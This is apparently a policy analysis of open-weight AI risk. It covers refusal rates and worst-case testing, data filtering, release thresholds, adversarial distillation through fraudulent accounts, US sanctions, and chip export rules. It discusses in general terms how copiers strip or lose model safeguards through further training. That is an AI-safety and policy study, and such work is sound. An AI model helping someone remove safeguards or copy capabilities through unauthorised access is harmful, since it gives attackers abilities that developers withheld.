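Worst-case testing assumes a model's safeguards are gone and checks whether the model would still give people an ability they lacked, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection reports that Beam, its first open-weight model, refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection also had outside companies test Beam before release. One of them, Irregular, which also tested Kimi K3, ran a separate cyber evaluation. An outside evaluation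 is more informative than a refusal rate, especially if the testers also try a version that someone has trained further.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also keep material on cyberattacks out of the training data, which would weaken the link between coding skill and attack skill. Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never learned. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call filtering one of the most durable defences available and cite studies in which filtered models resisted later harmful training far better than models patched after training.

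OpenAI had a less encouraging result with biology. It roughly halved some biology-related data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had the full amount. Halving the data is a much weaker step than removing it, so this result is compatible with the earlier finding.

Filtering training data is probably harder for cybersecurity than for biology. A developer can remove descriptions of exploits but can't remove code if the model is meant for programming, and an agent can look up published vulnerabilities while it works. Tse and colleagues concede more generally that filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies later.

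### A lower threshold for published models

Tse and colleagues wrote their November 2026 framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops open-weight models. They argue that a published model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Its publisher gives up the controls that the provider of a hosted model keeps. The publisher must also judge the model by what the best-equipped user could make of it, because one professional team can strip out the safeguards and upload the result for anyone to download.

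Suppose a provider's safeguards stop nine out of ten attempts at misuse, and attackers make as many attempts with a published model as with a hosted one. A published model that succeeds in 3% of attacks would then lead to as many successful attacks as a hosted model that would succeed in 30% without safeguards, so the threshold for published models might need to be a tenth as high. Tse and colleagues don't give a number for this adjustment. They recommend weighing together how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm.

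Because of the last of these, the same model could be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next. Publishing a model can improve society's defences, but it lowers overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers.

The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish models in the green zone and must hold back those in the red zone. For the yellow zone between them, Tse and colleagues suggest staged release or access for vetted researchers. Their example is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, broader access followed, and Z.ai published the parameters only after finishing its safety evaluations. But Z.ai allegedly tried to collect security training data for this same model from Fable. A company can therefore release a skill carefully even if it took that skill from someone else.

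Staged release controls who gets the ability and when, but its protection ends when the model is published. The framework also calls for only light checks on models well below the closed frontier. This is risky when the frontier is moving fast, because a model can be far behind the best closed models and still be the most dangerous one yet published.

Comparing each release only with what is already available has a similar flaw. If each new open model raised an attacker's success rate by 10% relative to the previous model, each increase would look small, but the rate would double after about eight releases. Tse et al. and Wallace et al. both warn about this accumulation.

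### Which acts are unlawful

Governments can act on the first link, the copying itself. Distillation is not illegal, as The Straits Times notes, but some ways of getting the data probably are. CNAS suggests that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The table sets out the likely position under US law.

| What the copier or supplier does | Likely legal position |
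|---|---|
| Trains a competing model on answers from an honest account | Breach of contract if the provider's terms forbid it |
| Gets access with fraudulent credentials | Possibly wire fraud and unauthorised computer access |
| Sells fraudulent credentials | Possibly a crime in many countries, and the payments may count as money laundering |
| Trains on an open-weight model whose licence permits it | Lawful |

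The legal position is less clear when a company buys other people's saved sessions, as SenseTime allegedly did. The buyer may never have agreed to the provider's terms, so the provider might have a claim only against the customers who sold the sessions.

Enforcing these laws abroad is slow. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on its cloud. It named defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS notes that such resellers can start again under new company names, and that one of them openly lists the cost of banned accounts among its operating expenses.

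US law also makes it harder for providers to cooperate. CNAS reports that companies hesitate to share signs of copying because of antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share account indicators, traffic patterns and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can compare hashes to find out that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Platforms already share hashes of terrorist content. Such guidance would take little effort and would help against campaigns that spread their requests over several providers.

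### The case against restricting the technique

A government could instead restrict distillation itself, but that would affect a lot of ordinary research, including the work behind NVIDIA's student models and Ai2's Olmo models. A broad ban would therefore hurt the open-weight developers that the US wants to compete with China's.

CNAS tries to avoid this by defining adversarial distillation narrowly, as extracting abilities on a large scale, through unauthorised access, for a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. This excludes a graduate student who collects a few thousand answers. It also excludes a fraudulent campaign by a French company, even though the same campaign by a Chinese company would count. That makes sense for a policy about rivalry with China, but it's poorly suited to the worry about attack-capable copies, because a published copy is equally useful to criminals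 wherever its developer is based.

Chinese developers are also unsure where the boundary lies between ordinary use of foreign models and organised collection of outputs for training. According to The Straits Times, they have asked their industry regulator to explain it. A clear answer would help honest companies and give US officials a specific standard to hold Beijing to.

### Memorandum, bills and sanctions

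On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House sent federal departments NSTM-4, a memorandum on adversarial distillation. It accuses foreign entities, mostly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. Defense One (2026) notes that the memorandum names no companies. Kratsios also announced steps to help US companies defend themselves and to hold those who copy their models accountable.

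Kratsios is fairly cautious in the memorandum about how much skill passes to the copy. Asia Times quotes him as writing that such copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". His claim about safeguards goes further than the research does. According to ASIS International, he writes that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. A copier could do that, but most of the safeguard loss researchers have measured comes from ordinary further training, whatever the developer intends.

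The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess such campaigns, publicly list those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled technology. In June, CNAS was still urging Congress to pass both bills.

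The Remote Access Security Act matters because the Commerce Department doesn't currently count answers from an API as controlled goods. The department's Entity List names foreign organisations that companies may not supply with controlled US goods without a licence. If the department added Moonshot to the list, Moonshot's reputation would suffer and US companies would have to screen for it, but they might still be allowed to answer its requests. CNAS therefore also proposes an emergency order that would forbid US companies to provide AI services to named organisations. The government would start with resellers and block a developer's assets only if the copying continued.

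A ban on service would add little against companies that Anthropic already refuses to serve and that allegedly gain access through false accounts. Blocking assets would hurt more, because it would cut a company off from the US financial system. But sanctions could not withdraw a model that the company had already published.

So far, the US government has mostly made threats. Collins (2026) reports in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. On 23 July, a few days after the accusation about Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to intellectual-property theft. In talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials made no concrete commitments.

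*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the US government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower response of technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for US open-weight models. A purchasing ban may protect government data, but it does not stop a criminal from downloading the model.

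### Limits on computing power

US rules already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. On 16 November, as Trump set off to meet Xi, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close that route. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will provide companies based in China, Russia and about 20 other countries with more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for US companies that meet reporting requirements.

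The rule took effect on 19 November. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data centres already serving such customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

This limits the training of large models far more than it limits distillation. The larger of He and colleagues' on-policy runs took 2,808 GPU-hours, which 750 similar chips could finish in under four hours. By contrast, Reflection used 10,500 newer chips for four weeks on the reinforcement learning for Beam alone. A company below the threshold could still copy an agent's skill into an existing model, but would struggle to build the next large one.

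Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA much the same. He expects safeguards against distillation to affect the next updates to existing models, and limits on remote computing to affect the large training runs behind new flagship models.

Reports from unnamed insiders fit this division. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, says that Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One source partly blamed better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot reportedly expects to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power.

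These accounts are some of the first evidence that US measures are slowing Chinese developers, though a company behind schedule has reason to blame others. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 the same week. It built the model on a smaller existing one and claims it performs like models three or four times its size.

Even a six-month delay would help defenders. In the earlier example, where organisations take three months on average to protect themselves, lengthening the lag from 7 to 13 months would cut the share still exposed from about 10% to about 1%. The chip rule therefore acts mainly on the last link, by delaying when an attacker can download a model with a given ability.

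But the benefit requires every developer of strong open models to slow down, and some may not. Paul Triolo, a consultant who also spoke to VOA, says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, who train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips. He calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

Chip limits may also make copying more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a developer short of computing power can pay for one answer from a US model and use it many times in training. Better protection against copying would therefore matter more as the chip rules tighten.

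Neither policy affects open-weight models from Western developers. Reflection describes Beam as competitive with larger models such as GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that AISI placed four to seven months behind the closed frontier. If that is accurate, an attacker who wants a model that capable no longer has to wait for a Chinese company to publish one.
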